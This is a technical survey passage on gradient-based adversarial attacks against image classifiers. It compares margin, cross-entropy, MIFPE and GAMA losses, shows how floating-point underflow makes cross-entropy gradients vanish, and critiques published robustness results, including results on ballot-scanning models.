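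They conclude that the defender should keep minimising cross-entropy while the attacker maximises a margin. The two sides then have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{j \neq y}\; \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \big(z_j(x') - z_y(x')\big).$$

The margin is positive exactly when a wrong class scores highest, so for any model, an adversarial example exists if and only if the maximum margin over the allowed inputs is positive. Because the margin is itself a maximum over the wrong classes, the attacker can also solve $K-1$ separate problems, one for each wrong class. This avoids the abrupt gradient changes that occur when the highest-scoring wrong class changes.

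Robey and colleagues construct a linear classifier to show that cross-entropy can fail even on a very simple model. The classifier has two input values and logits $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. The original input is $(0, -1)$, its true class is class 1, and the attacker may move it by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.8.

| Input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1), original | (1, 0, 0) | 0.551 | −1 | correct |
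| (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.970 | −0.2 | correct |
| (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.920 | 0.13 | wrong |

Cross-entropy is highest in the second row, where the attacker uses the whole budget to lower the true class's logit. In the third row, the attacker lowers that logit by less but raises class 3's logit above it. The same change also lowers class 2's logit, which reduces cross-entropy but does not affect whether the attack succeeds.

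Robey and colleagues locate the cross-entropy maximum from a plot, and a short calculation confirms it. If the attacker moves $x_1$ by $\eta$ and spends the rest of the budget on $x_2$, the loss increases with $\log\cosh\eta + \sqrt{0.64 - \eta^2}$. This expression is at most $\eta^2/2 + 0.8 - \eta^2/1.6 = 0.8 - \eta^2/8$, so it is greatest at $\eta = 0$. The failure depends on the norm. If the attacker could change each input value independently by up to 0.8, as under $\ell_\infty$, this model's cross-entropy would peak at a misclassified corner, although the failure still occurs for some other linear models under $\ell_\infty$.

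For a neural network, the guarantee applies only to the highest margin in the allowed region, which gradient ascent may not find. Robey and colleagues tested an attack called BETA (Best Targeted Attack), which runs gradient ascent on the logit difference for each wrong class and returns the best result. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model that they had trained with PGD. At the checkpoint that did best on held-out data, 40-step PGD left 45.91% accuracy and ten-step BETA left 43.64%, but BETA took ten steps for each of nine wrong classes, or 90 in total. At the last checkpoint of the same training run, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 39.45% accuracy compared with 40.21% for BETA.

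BETA with 30 steps came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. Targeted APGD with the same number of steps matched BETA on one model and found slightly more errors on the other eight. The results show that a simple margin attack can be strong, but they don't isolate the effect of replacing cross-entropy, because the attacks also differ in their optimisers, targets or computation.

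### Local peaks of the margin

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the problem of local peaks with a linear three-class model that has a single input value. A version with specific numbers makes it easier to follow. Let $\delta$ be the change to the input, between −1 and 1, let class 1 be the true class, and let

$$z_2 - z_1 = -1 + 0.8\delta, \qquad z_3 - z_1 = -1 - 1.2\delta.$$

The margin is the larger of the two differences. It is lowest at $\delta = 0$ and rises to −0.2 at the right end and 0.2 at the left. Of these two ends, only the left is misclassified. PGD with small steps climbs whichever side it starts on, so a random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%. The gradient at the right end still points outwards, so it doesn't indicate that a better point exists.

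An attacker who instead maximizes each difference in a separate run always succeeds with two runs. The run on class 2 goes to the right end and fails. The run on class 3 succeeds from any starting point, because its difference is a straight line that rises all the way to the left end. In a harder example from Gowal and colleagues, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time, so a single start succeeds about 13% of the time.

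Cross-entropy also has a valley in this model, but at $\delta = 0.20$. Class 3's difference is steeper, so it influences the cross-entropy gradient more, even where class 2 is slightly ahead. About 60% of starts therefore lead to the error, and two restarts succeed about 84% of the time. With other slopes, the margin would have the advantage. The margin's sign always identifies an error correctly, but following its gradient isn't always a more reliable way to find one than following cross-entropy's.

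Gowal and colleagues then drew a million random linear classifiers and attacked those for which at least one wrong class was reachable. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. With more classes, the success rate also fell when fewer wrong classes were reachable. This is a problem for robustness testing, because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes reachable.

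### MultiTargeted and its guarantee

Gowal and colleagues propose MultiTargeted, an attack that changes the surrogate from one restart to the next. Each run uses PGD to maximise $z_t - z_y$ for one wrong class $t$. With ten classes, 180 runs allow 20 for each of the nine wrong classes. The attacker can save computation by trying only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, and later attacks reduce the computation further.

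Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the highest margin within $K-1$ runs if the allowed region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the model is linear throughout it.

1. On a linear model, each difference $z_t - z_y$ is a linear function of the input. A linear function on a convex region has no local peak below its highest value, so gradient ascent can reach the maximum from any start. Under $\ell_\infty$, the sign of each pixel's derivative never changes, and every pixel with a nonzero derivative simply moves to its limit.
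2. The margin at any input is the largest of these differences. Its highest value over the region is therefore the largest of the $K-1$ separate maxima, and the run that targets the corresponding class finds it.
3. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee. On a linear model, both the margin and cross-entropy are convex functions of the input, which may curve upwards towards several separate peaks at the edge of the region.

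The usual $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ regions are convex, so linearity is the assumption that can fail. In a deep network, a convex set of images can produce a non-convex set of logits. Since the last layer is usually linear, Gowal and colleagues treat the set of logits as the region the attack must move within. If this set is convex, MultiTargeted should have an advantage by the same reasoning, but if it has bends or separate arms, a run aimed at one class can get stuck in the wrong arm.

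In one example with a linear classifier and a non-convex region, ordinary PGD on the margin reaches the best attack from more starting points than MultiTargeted does. In a second example, the input is shifted slightly, and MultiTargeted reaches the best attack from more starting points. A linear classifier is therefore not enough to rank the two attacks when the region isn't convex, and no general theorem can rank them on deep networks.

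### Results on trained networks

Gowal and colleagues compared the two attacks on adversarially trained models, giving each 180 runs of 1,000 steps per image. The table shows the accuracy that remained. TRADES is another method of adversarial training.

| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues | 91.98% | 92.96% |
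| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

MultiTargeted found more errors on both CIFAR-10 models and the smaller MNIST model, and ordinary PGD found more on the two larger MNIST models. The differences are at most one percentage point. To see whether linearity could explain the pattern, Gowal and colleagues computed logit gradients at 100 random points around each of ten test images. In a perfectly linear model, each logit has the same gradient everywhere. The gradients varied least on the CIFAR-10 models and the smaller MNIST model, as the theory predicts. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only a few models and they differ in other ways.

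The tuning favoured ordinary PGD. For each model, PGD's optimiser, step size and loss were chosen by a search that kept the strongest version, while MultiTargeted used fixed settings that the search also included. This makes MultiTargeted's wins more convincing, and it may explain some of PGD's advantage on MNIST. With nine times as many runs, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of the two larger MNIST models to 88.45% and 92.05%, about level with PGD's original results, so more runs were enough to find most of the errors it had missed.

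On four CIFAR-10 models, Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD stopped improving as they added restarts, and that MultiTargeted with one run per class beat hundreds of ordinary restarts. The theory would predict this if, for some images, very few starting points led to an error. On three ImageNet models, at equal compute, MultiTargeted was stronger once it targeted at least the two highest-scoring wrong classes. The choice of surrogate affected the comparison between defences as well as the accuracy figures. Ordinary PGD had suggested that a network with added denoising layers was more robust than a standard one, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equal.

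### Average loss as a measure of robustness

A high loss on one image need not mean that the model is wrong, so the average loss over many images may also be a poor guide to robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD partly because it reached similar cross-entropy values from different starts, though they acknowledged that isolated peaks with much higher losses might exist. Similar values also would not rule out a missed error within the undecided range, where one point could be correctly classified and another could be an adversarial example.

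In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Dhairysheel Durgule compared two adversarially trained versions of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing pictures. One version was trained at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the other at 0.2. Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD on each version, using 3,000 images that the model initially classified correctly, and averaged the cross-entropy at each step. The two curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, and concludes that mean loss doesn't reliably distinguish more robust models from less robust ones.

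That comparison mixes two perturbation budgets, since the loss curves come from attacks at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the accuracies from attacks at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The curves were computed at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 percentage points, so similar losses went with fairly similar robustness. The large accuracy gap at $\epsilon = 0.2$ shows that one model loses its robustness under larger changes, but the published curves don't cover that budget, so they don't show whether the cross-entropy losses would also differ there. The accuracy tests also used three restarts, while each curve came from a single start.

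Durgule also recorded the step at which each image was first misclassified, and argues that this separates the models more clearly. A model trained without attacks usually failed at the first step, the model trained at 0.1 failed at varying steps, and with the model trained at 0.2, many images went all 20 steps without being misclassified. This measure is based on predictions, unlike the loss curves, so the share of images never misclassified is a form of robust accuracy.

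Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks models in the same order as robust accuracy only if it is, in effect, the 0-1 loss. Such a loss takes one value for all correct answers and a higher value for all wrong ones, apart from an offset that may depend on the label. Even the margin loss does not meet this condition. Suppose one model classifies every image correctly with a lead of 0.1, while another leads by 10 on nine images out of ten and trails by 1 on the tenth. Their average margin losses are −0.1 and −8.9, so the second model looks safer by average loss even though it makes more errors.

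With cross-entropy, a model that is always right can have a higher loss than one that is always wrong. With ten classes, a model that gives the true class just over 10% and spreads the rest evenly is always right, but its loss is near 2.3. The loss is only about 0.71 for a model that is always wrong because it gives the true class 49% and one wrong class 51%. Le and colleagues prove that, at any positive perturbation budget, the model with the higher loss can make no errors while the other fails on almost every input.

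They then looked for reversals among trained CIFAR-10 models, comparing one model with eight others at a budget of 8/255. For each model, they computed the worst accuracy and the highest cross-entropy over the same set of attack points. In one pair, the model with the higher robust accuracy also had the higher cross-entropy. They had searched for those points using logit differences, so they may have missed points with higher cross-entropy. In a second test, they hand-picked an unaltered image for each pair that one model misclassified, while the other model was right on every point in its set. In every pair, the model that was wrong had the lower cross-entropy.

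## Experiments that change the scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant does not change its predictions, so the rescaled model has the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy as the original. If an attack leaves the two versions with different accuracies, it has missed adversarial examples for at least one of them.

Rescaling the logits doesn't change the steps PGD takes with the margin or DLR loss, but it does change them with cross-entropy. It alters how much weight the cross-entropy gradient gives each wrong class, and how much of that gradient is lost to limited floating-point precision. Because these two effects occur together, the experiments are harder to interpret than they look.

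### How rounding removes the gradient

In the three-class example, the logits are (4, 2, 1) and the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). The table lists the gradient with respect to the scaled logits at larger scales.

| Scale | Exact gradient | In 32-bit arithmetic | In 64-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×10 | (−2×10⁻⁹, 2×10⁻⁹, 9×10⁻¹⁴) | (0, 2×10⁻⁹, 9×10⁻¹⁴) | same as exact |
| ×100 | (−10⁻⁸⁷, 10⁻⁸⁷, 5×10⁻¹³¹) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 10⁻⁸⁷, 5×10⁻¹³¹) |

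At ten times the scale, $1 - p_y$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1, and the true class's coefficient, $p_y - 1$, becomes zero. The wrong classes keep their coefficients because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero. The attack still pushes class 2's logit up but no longer pushes class 1's down.

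Losing the coefficient for class 1, the true class, can reverse a step. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises class 1's logit at a rate of 2 and class 2's at a rate of 0.5, and has no effect on class 3's. Brightening the pixel would widen the true class's lead, so the attack should darken it. Without class 1's coefficient, the computed derivative is positive, so the attack brightens the pixel.

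When the logits are a hundred times larger, the largest coefficient is about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the coefficient underflows, meaning the computer stores it as zero. All three coefficients are then zero, so a PGD step leaves the image unchanged.

In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) calculate how far the top logit must lead the next one for the whole gradient to underflow. The gap is about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. In the example, using 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's coefficient becomes zero at about 8 times the original logit scale, and the last of the other coefficients becomes zero at about 52 times.

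### Defensive distillation and a rescaled CIFAR-10 model

Researchers first ran into this problem with a defence called defensive distillation, which divides a network's logits by a large constant, the temperature, before softmax during training but not when the network is used. The logits that reach softmax are then larger by that factor, which can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attacks that work directly on the logits defeat the defence. Croce and Hein credit them with observing the vanishing gradients.

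Croce and Hein tested the effect of scale on one CIFAR-10 model, which Atzmon and colleagues had trained in 2019 with a defence based on neural level sets. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and at each scale ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images at $\epsilon = 0.031$. They recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate measurement of robust accuracy without changing the model's decisions.

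The divisor had to be so large because this model's logits are very large. Yu and Xu measured the gap between its two highest logits on CIFAR-10 images and found values in the thousands, up to roughly 25,000. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 leaves 1,000, which is still far beyond the 32-bit limit. Dividing it by 100 leaves 100, which is about the limit, and dividing it by 1,000 leaves 10.

A better optimiser doesn't solve the problem. APGD with cross-entropy lowered the unscaled model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, whereas the targeted DLR attack in AutoAttack lowered it to 41.16%. GAMA, whose loss uses softmax probabilities, did no better than cross-entropy in Yu and Xu's tests, leaving accuracy at 79.69%. The margin loss, which doesn't use softmax, lowered it to 40.07%.

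### A loss that sets its own scale

Yu and Xu propose a loss that rescales the logits at every step. They call it MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", and define it as

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}} = L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest logits and $T$ is a constant, which they set to about 1. The attack treats $\Delta$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, then recalculates it for the next step. (The Jitter loss also rescales the logits before softmax.) In the example, $\Delta = 2$, so MIFPE with $T = 1$ applies cross-entropy to (2, 1, 0.5). At ten or a hundred times the scale, it arrives at the same three numbers, and nothing underflows.

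MIFPE is a poor measure of the attack's progress. If the true logit in the example falls from 4 to 2.2, the image moves much closer to being misclassified, but MIFPE drops from 0.46 to 0.32 because the attack recalculates the scale. With two classes, MIFPE is 0.313 for every correctly classified image. An optimiser such as APGD, which uses the loss to set its step size and choose where to resume, would therefore need another measure of progress.

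For their main comparison, Yu and Xu used 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size, varying only the loss. The table gives the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models whose logit gaps they also plotted. Hypersphere embedding is another robust training method. The last column gives the lowest figure they found on RobustBench, which came from a combination of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

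| Defence | Gap between top two logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | below 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | up to about 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Neural level sets | thousands | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |

MIFPE was the strongest of these four losses on every model tested. On 19 CIFAR-10 models under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it beat cross-entropy by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points, except on the level-set model, where the difference was 39.1. It beat the margin loss by up to 2.2 points and DLR by 0.5 to 5.0. The gains over cross-entropy were 2.6 to 3.9 points on three ImageNet models, but at most 0.25 on MNIST, again excluding a level-set model. Removing the momentum and the step schedule made little difference. On the TRADES model, plain PGD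 left 55.46% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 53.42% with MIFPE.

Yu and Xu also added MIFPE to existing attacks on the level-set model. With MIFPE, a single gradient step left 49.76% accuracy instead of 79.83%, and APGD left 40.49% instead of the 45.90% it left with DLR. Under AutoAttack, which already includes attacks that avoid cross-entropy, accuracy fell only from 40.22% to 39.89%. The caption for these results names TRADES, but 40.22% is the AutoAttack figure that Croce and Hein reported for the level-set model.

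Underflow clearly explains why cross-entropy fails on the level-set model, where the margin loss does as well as MIFPE because both avoid the zeros that underflow produces. The other two models have logit gaps far below the 32-bit limit, so underflow can't explain their results. Cross-entropy did particularly badly on the hypersphere model, which has the smallest gaps of the three.

### Rounding or a different push

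Yu and Xu attribute the remaining gains to rounding errors too small to make the gradient zero. To test this, they attacked the TRADES model with different values of $T$, keeping $T$ fixed during each attack. In 16-bit arithmetic, the attack was strongest near $T = 1$ and weakened on either side. The relative error of the cross-entropy gradient, which they calculated separately on a two-class problem in 16-bit arithmetic, was also smallest near $T = 1$. They took this as evidence that rounding error controls the attack's strength.

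However, changing $T$ also changes how the attack divides its upward push among the wrong classes. In the example, the runner-up gets 51% of that push at $T = 0.1$, 62% at $T = 1$ and 99% at $T = 10$. On a ten-class model, a very small $T$ would give all nine wrong classes nearly equal weight. If an attack performed best somewhere between an even spread and near-total concentration, it would show the same pattern without any rounding error.

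With $T$ fixed at 1, MIFPE also divides the gradient among the classes differently from cross-entropy as the attack proceeds. The table shows the runner-up's share for different values of the true class's logit in the example.

| True logit | Cross-entropy | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73% | 52% |
| 4 | 73% | 62% |
| 2.2 | 73% | 99% |

MIFPE spreads its gradient across the wrong classes when the true class is far ahead and concentrates it on the runner-up near the decision boundary, much as the probability margin does. It would therefore differ from cross-entropy even in exact arithmetic.

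Higher precision can help distinguish between the two explanations because it reduces rounding error without changing the intended weights. Yu and Xu repeated the fixed-$T$ attacks on the TRADES model in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The pattern was similar at each precision, except that underflow made the attack fail at a different $T$. The model's accuracy under ordinary PGD was nearly the same at all three precisions.

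They conclude that extra precision takes too much computation to be a practical remedy, but the result is also evidence against rounding as the cause. A 64-bit number has 29 more binary digits of precision than a 32-bit one, which makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller. If those errors had been weakening cross-entropy attacks, ordinary PGD should have become stronger in 64-bit arithmetic and lost most of its disadvantage. The fixed-$T$ attack at $T = 1$ is the same as PGD with MIFPE, so the benefit of rescaling also persisted at a precision where rounding should hardly matter. The result covers only one model, but for that model the change in weights is the better explanation.

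The same explanation would also account for the result on the hypersphere model. When all the logits are close together, softmax gives the wrong classes similar probabilities, so the cross-entropy gradient is spread across them instead of concentrated on one. MIFPE enlarges small gaps between logits as well as shrinking large ones. Yu and Xu don't report a 64-bit run on this model, so the explanation is untested in this case.

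Two further experiments fit either account. Yu and Xu tracked the true class's lead over the runner-up on images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the lead shrank quickly and then stayed just above zero, while under MIFPE it fell smoothly below zero. They attribute this difference to rounding errors that grow near the boundary, but MIFPE also shifts almost all its push to the runner-up there.

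In the other experiment, Yu and Xu used underflow deliberately, scaling the logits so that only a chosen number of them had nonzero probabilities. The attack on the TRADES model grew stronger as more logits were included, which they took as a reason to keep all the logits, unlike the margin and DLR losses, which discard some. But including more logits requires a smaller scale factor. In the example, class 3 drops out when the scale factor reaches about 34. Just below that factor, its weight is about $10^{-15}$ times the runner-up's, too small to affect the sign of almost any pixel's derivative. The improvement could easily come from the smaller scale factor instead of the additional logits.

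### The 2025 scale factor and its error bound

Yu and colleagues later tried to replace the choice of $T = 1$ with a derived value. They start from the part of the cross-entropy gradient that raises the runner-up relative to the true class. With scale factor $c = t/\Delta$, its relative error while the model is still right is

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\left|c\,(1 - p^c_{\pi_1})\,\nabla_x(z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_1})\right|},$$

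where $p^c$ denotes the probabilities after scaling and $\varepsilon$ is the absolute rounding error (here not the perturbation budget). They assume that $\varepsilon$ can be as large as a constant set by the number format: $2^{-10}$ for 16 bits, $2^{-23}$ for 32 and $2^{-52}$ for 64. With a constant on top, the worst-case error is smallest when the denominator is largest. The logit gradients don't depend on $t$, so the problem reduces to maximising $c(1 - p^c_{\pi_1})$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

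$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{\pi_1})\,e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}.$$

Since $B$ and $S$ depend on $t$ through $c$, this equation is solved numerically. The solution is $t^* \approx 1.23$ in the example and about 1.28 in any two-class problem. The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates $t^*$ at each step and uses a different formula once the attack has succeeded. In the example, T-MIFPE raises the runner-up's share only from 62% to 65%.

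The assumption of a constant error bound is hard to defend. The 32-bit bound, $2^{-23}$, or about $10^{-7}$, is the spacing between numbers just above 1. The rounding error for a number near $2 \times 10^{-9}$ is only about $10^{-16}$. Rounding error is roughly a constant fraction of the number until the number approaches underflow, so shrinking a gradient doesn't by itself make it less accurate.

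The assumption does fit the true class's coefficient when code computes $p_y$ and then subtracts 1. The result keeps the error in $p_y$, which is up to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ no matter how small the result is. This is why the coefficient disappears in the example at ten times the scale. At the original scale, though, $1 - p_y$ is 0.156, so the error is about one part in five million and could change a pixel's step only if the contributions of the different classes cancelled almost exactly.

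T-MIFPE's measured gains over MIFPE are correspondingly small, at most about 0.2 percentage points. It was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both ImageNet models, leaving 30.08% and 25.72% accuracy compared with 30.06% and 25.64%. On 15 CIFAR-10 models under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, T-MIFPE beat DLR by 0.5 to 5.0 points. It beat cross-entropy by 39.0 points on the level-set model and by 0.6 to 3.2 on the other 14. It also beat the margin loss by 0.4 to 2.2 points on those 14, but was 0.05 points weaker on the level-set model. On one model, trained with a method called MMA, T-MIFPE left 47.05% accuracy while AutoAttack left 39.76%, so an attack with a well-chosen scale can still miss many errors.

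### Ballot scanners with only two classes

The effect of rounding is easier to isolate in a two-class model, because the cross-entropy and margin gradients are parallel and, in exact arithmetic, APGD would follow the same path with either loss.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They trained models without any defence on two collections of greyscale images. One contained only blank and filled bubbles, while the other also included artificial marks that were hard to classify. They then ran 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and counted the images whose gradient was zero at every pixel in the first step.

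A ResNet-20 trained on the simpler collection had zero gradients on all 500 filled and all 500 blank bubbles. A small three-layer network had zero gradients on all the filled bubbles but on none of the blank ones, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) had no zero gradients on either. The two networks had no defence, but their gradients vanished because they had become so confident on an easy task.

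Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem by hand on two similar images. One had logits of (49.2, −48.6) and a zero gradient, and the other had logits of (18.5, −18.1) and a nonzero gradient. The first gap, 97.8, is slightly below Yu and Xu's 32-bit limit of 103.3. That limit includes very small numbers that computers store with reduced precision. Hardware that treats those numbers as zero would produce a zero gradient once the gap exceeds about 87. Both gradients should be nonzero in 64-bit arithmetic, but Mahmood and colleagues did not test this. They add that their graphics processors run some calculations at lower precision by default, which can make zero gradients more common.

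The next experiment compared APGD using cross-entropy with APGD using DLR. The denominator of DLR requires a third class, so the experiment dropped it and used only the margin. The table gives robust accuracy at three $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Except where noted, the models were trained on the harder collection.

| Model | Loss | 8/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, simpler collection | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
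| | Margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, a larger network | Cross-entropy | 100% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Margin | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SVM | Cross-entropy | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Margin | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can turn any image into any other, including a blank bubble into a filled one. The true robust accuracy is therefore zero, and any measured accuracy above zero means the attack failed on some images. The rising figures also can't reflect the model's true robust accuracy, which can't increase with the budget because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

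The SVM, which had no zero gradients on these bubbles, gave the same results with both losses, as expected from the algebra. CaiT, a transformer network, gave results that differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The large differences on ResNet-20 are the clearest evidence in these experiments that finite precision alone can make cross-entropy fail. A few differences remain unexplained, including the one on Twins, another transformer. Cross-entropy left 24.3% accuracy at 4/255 and the margin loss left 1.1%, but the zero-gradient counts don't cover that model.

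Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) met a milder version of the problem in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They trained new ballot classifiers on images that included simulated check marks, crosses and scribbles, and first attacked them using APGD with cross-entropy at the full 255/255 budget. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on five of the six models they list, including both ResNet-20s. On the sixth, a CaiT model, accuracy was still 1.7% (17 of 1,000 images) even after extensive tuning.

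Kamal and colleagues switched to the two-class margin that Mahmood and colleagues used, and accuracy on that model fell to 0%. The gradients of the two losses should be parallel, so rounding is the obvious possible cause of the difference. But Kamal and colleagues also adjusted the number of steps, the step size and the random starts for each model, and they don't give separate settings for the two losses. Counting the zero gradients on those 17 images, or repeating the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic with the same settings, would show whether rounding was the cause.

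## Squared-error losses and what ablations show

Squared error depends on the softmax probabilities, as cross-entropy does, but its gradient shrinks faster as the model becomes more confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, this gradient should round to zero at about half the logit gap needed for cross-entropy's, because it involves the product of two tiny probabilities. Two attacks nevertheless use a squared or Euclidean distance as one part of a larger loss, and both did well against the losses their designers compared them with. Those results are for each attack as a whole, so measuring the distance's own contribution requires an ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time.

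### GAMA and its fading squared term

GAMA stands for Guided Adversarial Margin Attack. Its loss is the probability margin plus a squared distance:

$$L_{\text{GAMA}} = \max_{i \neq y} p_i(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The distance runs from the model's output on the clean image $x$, not from the one-hot label. Sriramanan and colleagues start the weight $\lambda$ at 50 and lower it steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, so the last 75 steps maximise the probability margin alone. Each pixel starts at $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from its original value, chosen at random. The step size is $2\epsilon$ at first, and the attack divides it by ten at step 60 and again at step 85. (On MNIST, $\lambda$ starts at 5 and fades over 50 steps.)

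Sriramanan and colleagues justify the extra term by analogy with graduated optimisation, which first climbs a smoothed version of a difficult function and then gradually restores the original. They illustrate it with

$$f(x) = 1 - x(x-2)(x+1)^2 .$$

Climbing from $x = -2$ leads to a low peak at $x = -1$, where $f$ is 1. The highest peak, about 5.85, is at $x \approx 1.37$, on the far side of a dip. Adding $(x+2)^2$ removes the dip and leaves a single peak near $x = 1.70$. As the weight on the added term falls from 1 to 0, that peak moves to 1.37 and the search follows it. This shows that the method can work, but a squared distance between probabilities is not guaranteed to smooth a real network's loss in the same way. Sriramanan and colleagues plot one case where it does smooth the loss, for a network trained against single-step attacks.

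They also compare the term to momentum. Its gradient is

$$2\sum_i \big(p_i(x') - p_i(x)\big)\,\nabla_{x'} p_i(x'),$$

so a class whose probability has already changed a lot gets more weight in the next step. Suppose the clean logits are (4, 2, 1) and a few steps have moved them to (3.5, 2, 1.5). Class 3 has gained slightly more probability than class 2, and the squared term gives class 2, the runner-up, 61% of the upward push. If class 3's logit had stayed at 1, the runner-up would get 80%. The term is also powerful early on: at (3.5, 2, 1.5) with $\lambda = 50$, its coefficient for the true class is about ten times the margin's.

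A conference reviewer of the paper by Sriramanan and colleagues pointed out an awkward consequence of the momentum comparison. If the attack starts from the clean image, the two outputs are identical, so the squared term has no gradient and can't guide the first step. The random start avoids this if the distance is measured from the clean image, as in the formula. In the algorithm listing, the distance is measured from the random starting point instead, so the term is still zero at the first step.

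### What the squared term adds

The ablation uses one CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. The table gives its robust accuracy.

| Attack | 100 steps, one run | 100 steps, five restarts | 10 steps, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61% | 55.27% | 56.70% |
| Logit margin | 54.19% | 54.07% | 55.04% |
| Probability margin | 53.94% | 53.80% | 54.87% |
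| Probability margin and squared term | 53.73% | 53.54% | 54.96% |
| Full GAMA | 53.29% | 53.17% | 54.95% |

With 100 steps and one run, replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin lowers accuracy by 1.42 percentage points. Computing the margin from probabilities instead of logits lowers it by another 0.25 points, and adding the squared term lowers it by another 0.21, or 21 of the 10,000 test images. The last change, which appears to be the random start at $\pm\epsilon$, lowers it by another 0.44. The squared term therefore accounts for about a tenth of GAMA's advantage over cross-entropy on this model. The reviewer quoted above also complained that the term helped only "to a very limited extent" and that the margin helped much more.

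With ten steps, where Sriramanan and colleagues held $\lambda$ constant, the squared term made no useful difference. Replacing PGD with the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards a corner of the allowed region at each step, had more effect, lowering ten-step accuracy from 54.95% to 54.27%. At 100 steps, the choice between sign steps and the Adam optimiser changed accuracy by 0.37 points, also more than the squared term did.

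The small gain at 100 steps may still be real, since it also appears with five restarts. But the table adds the components in only one order, and has no row for the margin with the $\pm\epsilon$ start but without the squared term. It also doesn't show why a squared distance should work better than an added cross-entropy term, which, as another reviewer pointed out, would also take every class into account.

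Sriramanan and colleagues also tested the whole attack on ten CIFAR-10 models, again with 100 steps. The next table shows how much lower robust accuracy was under GAMA than under each alternative, as a range over the ten models. FAB is the minimum-distance attack included in AutoAttack.

| Alternative attack, one run | GAMA's advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 2.05 to 5.44 |
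| APGD with cross-entropy | 1.74 to 4.57 |
| APGD with DLR | 0.88 to 3.10 |
| FAB | 0.31 to 1.07 |

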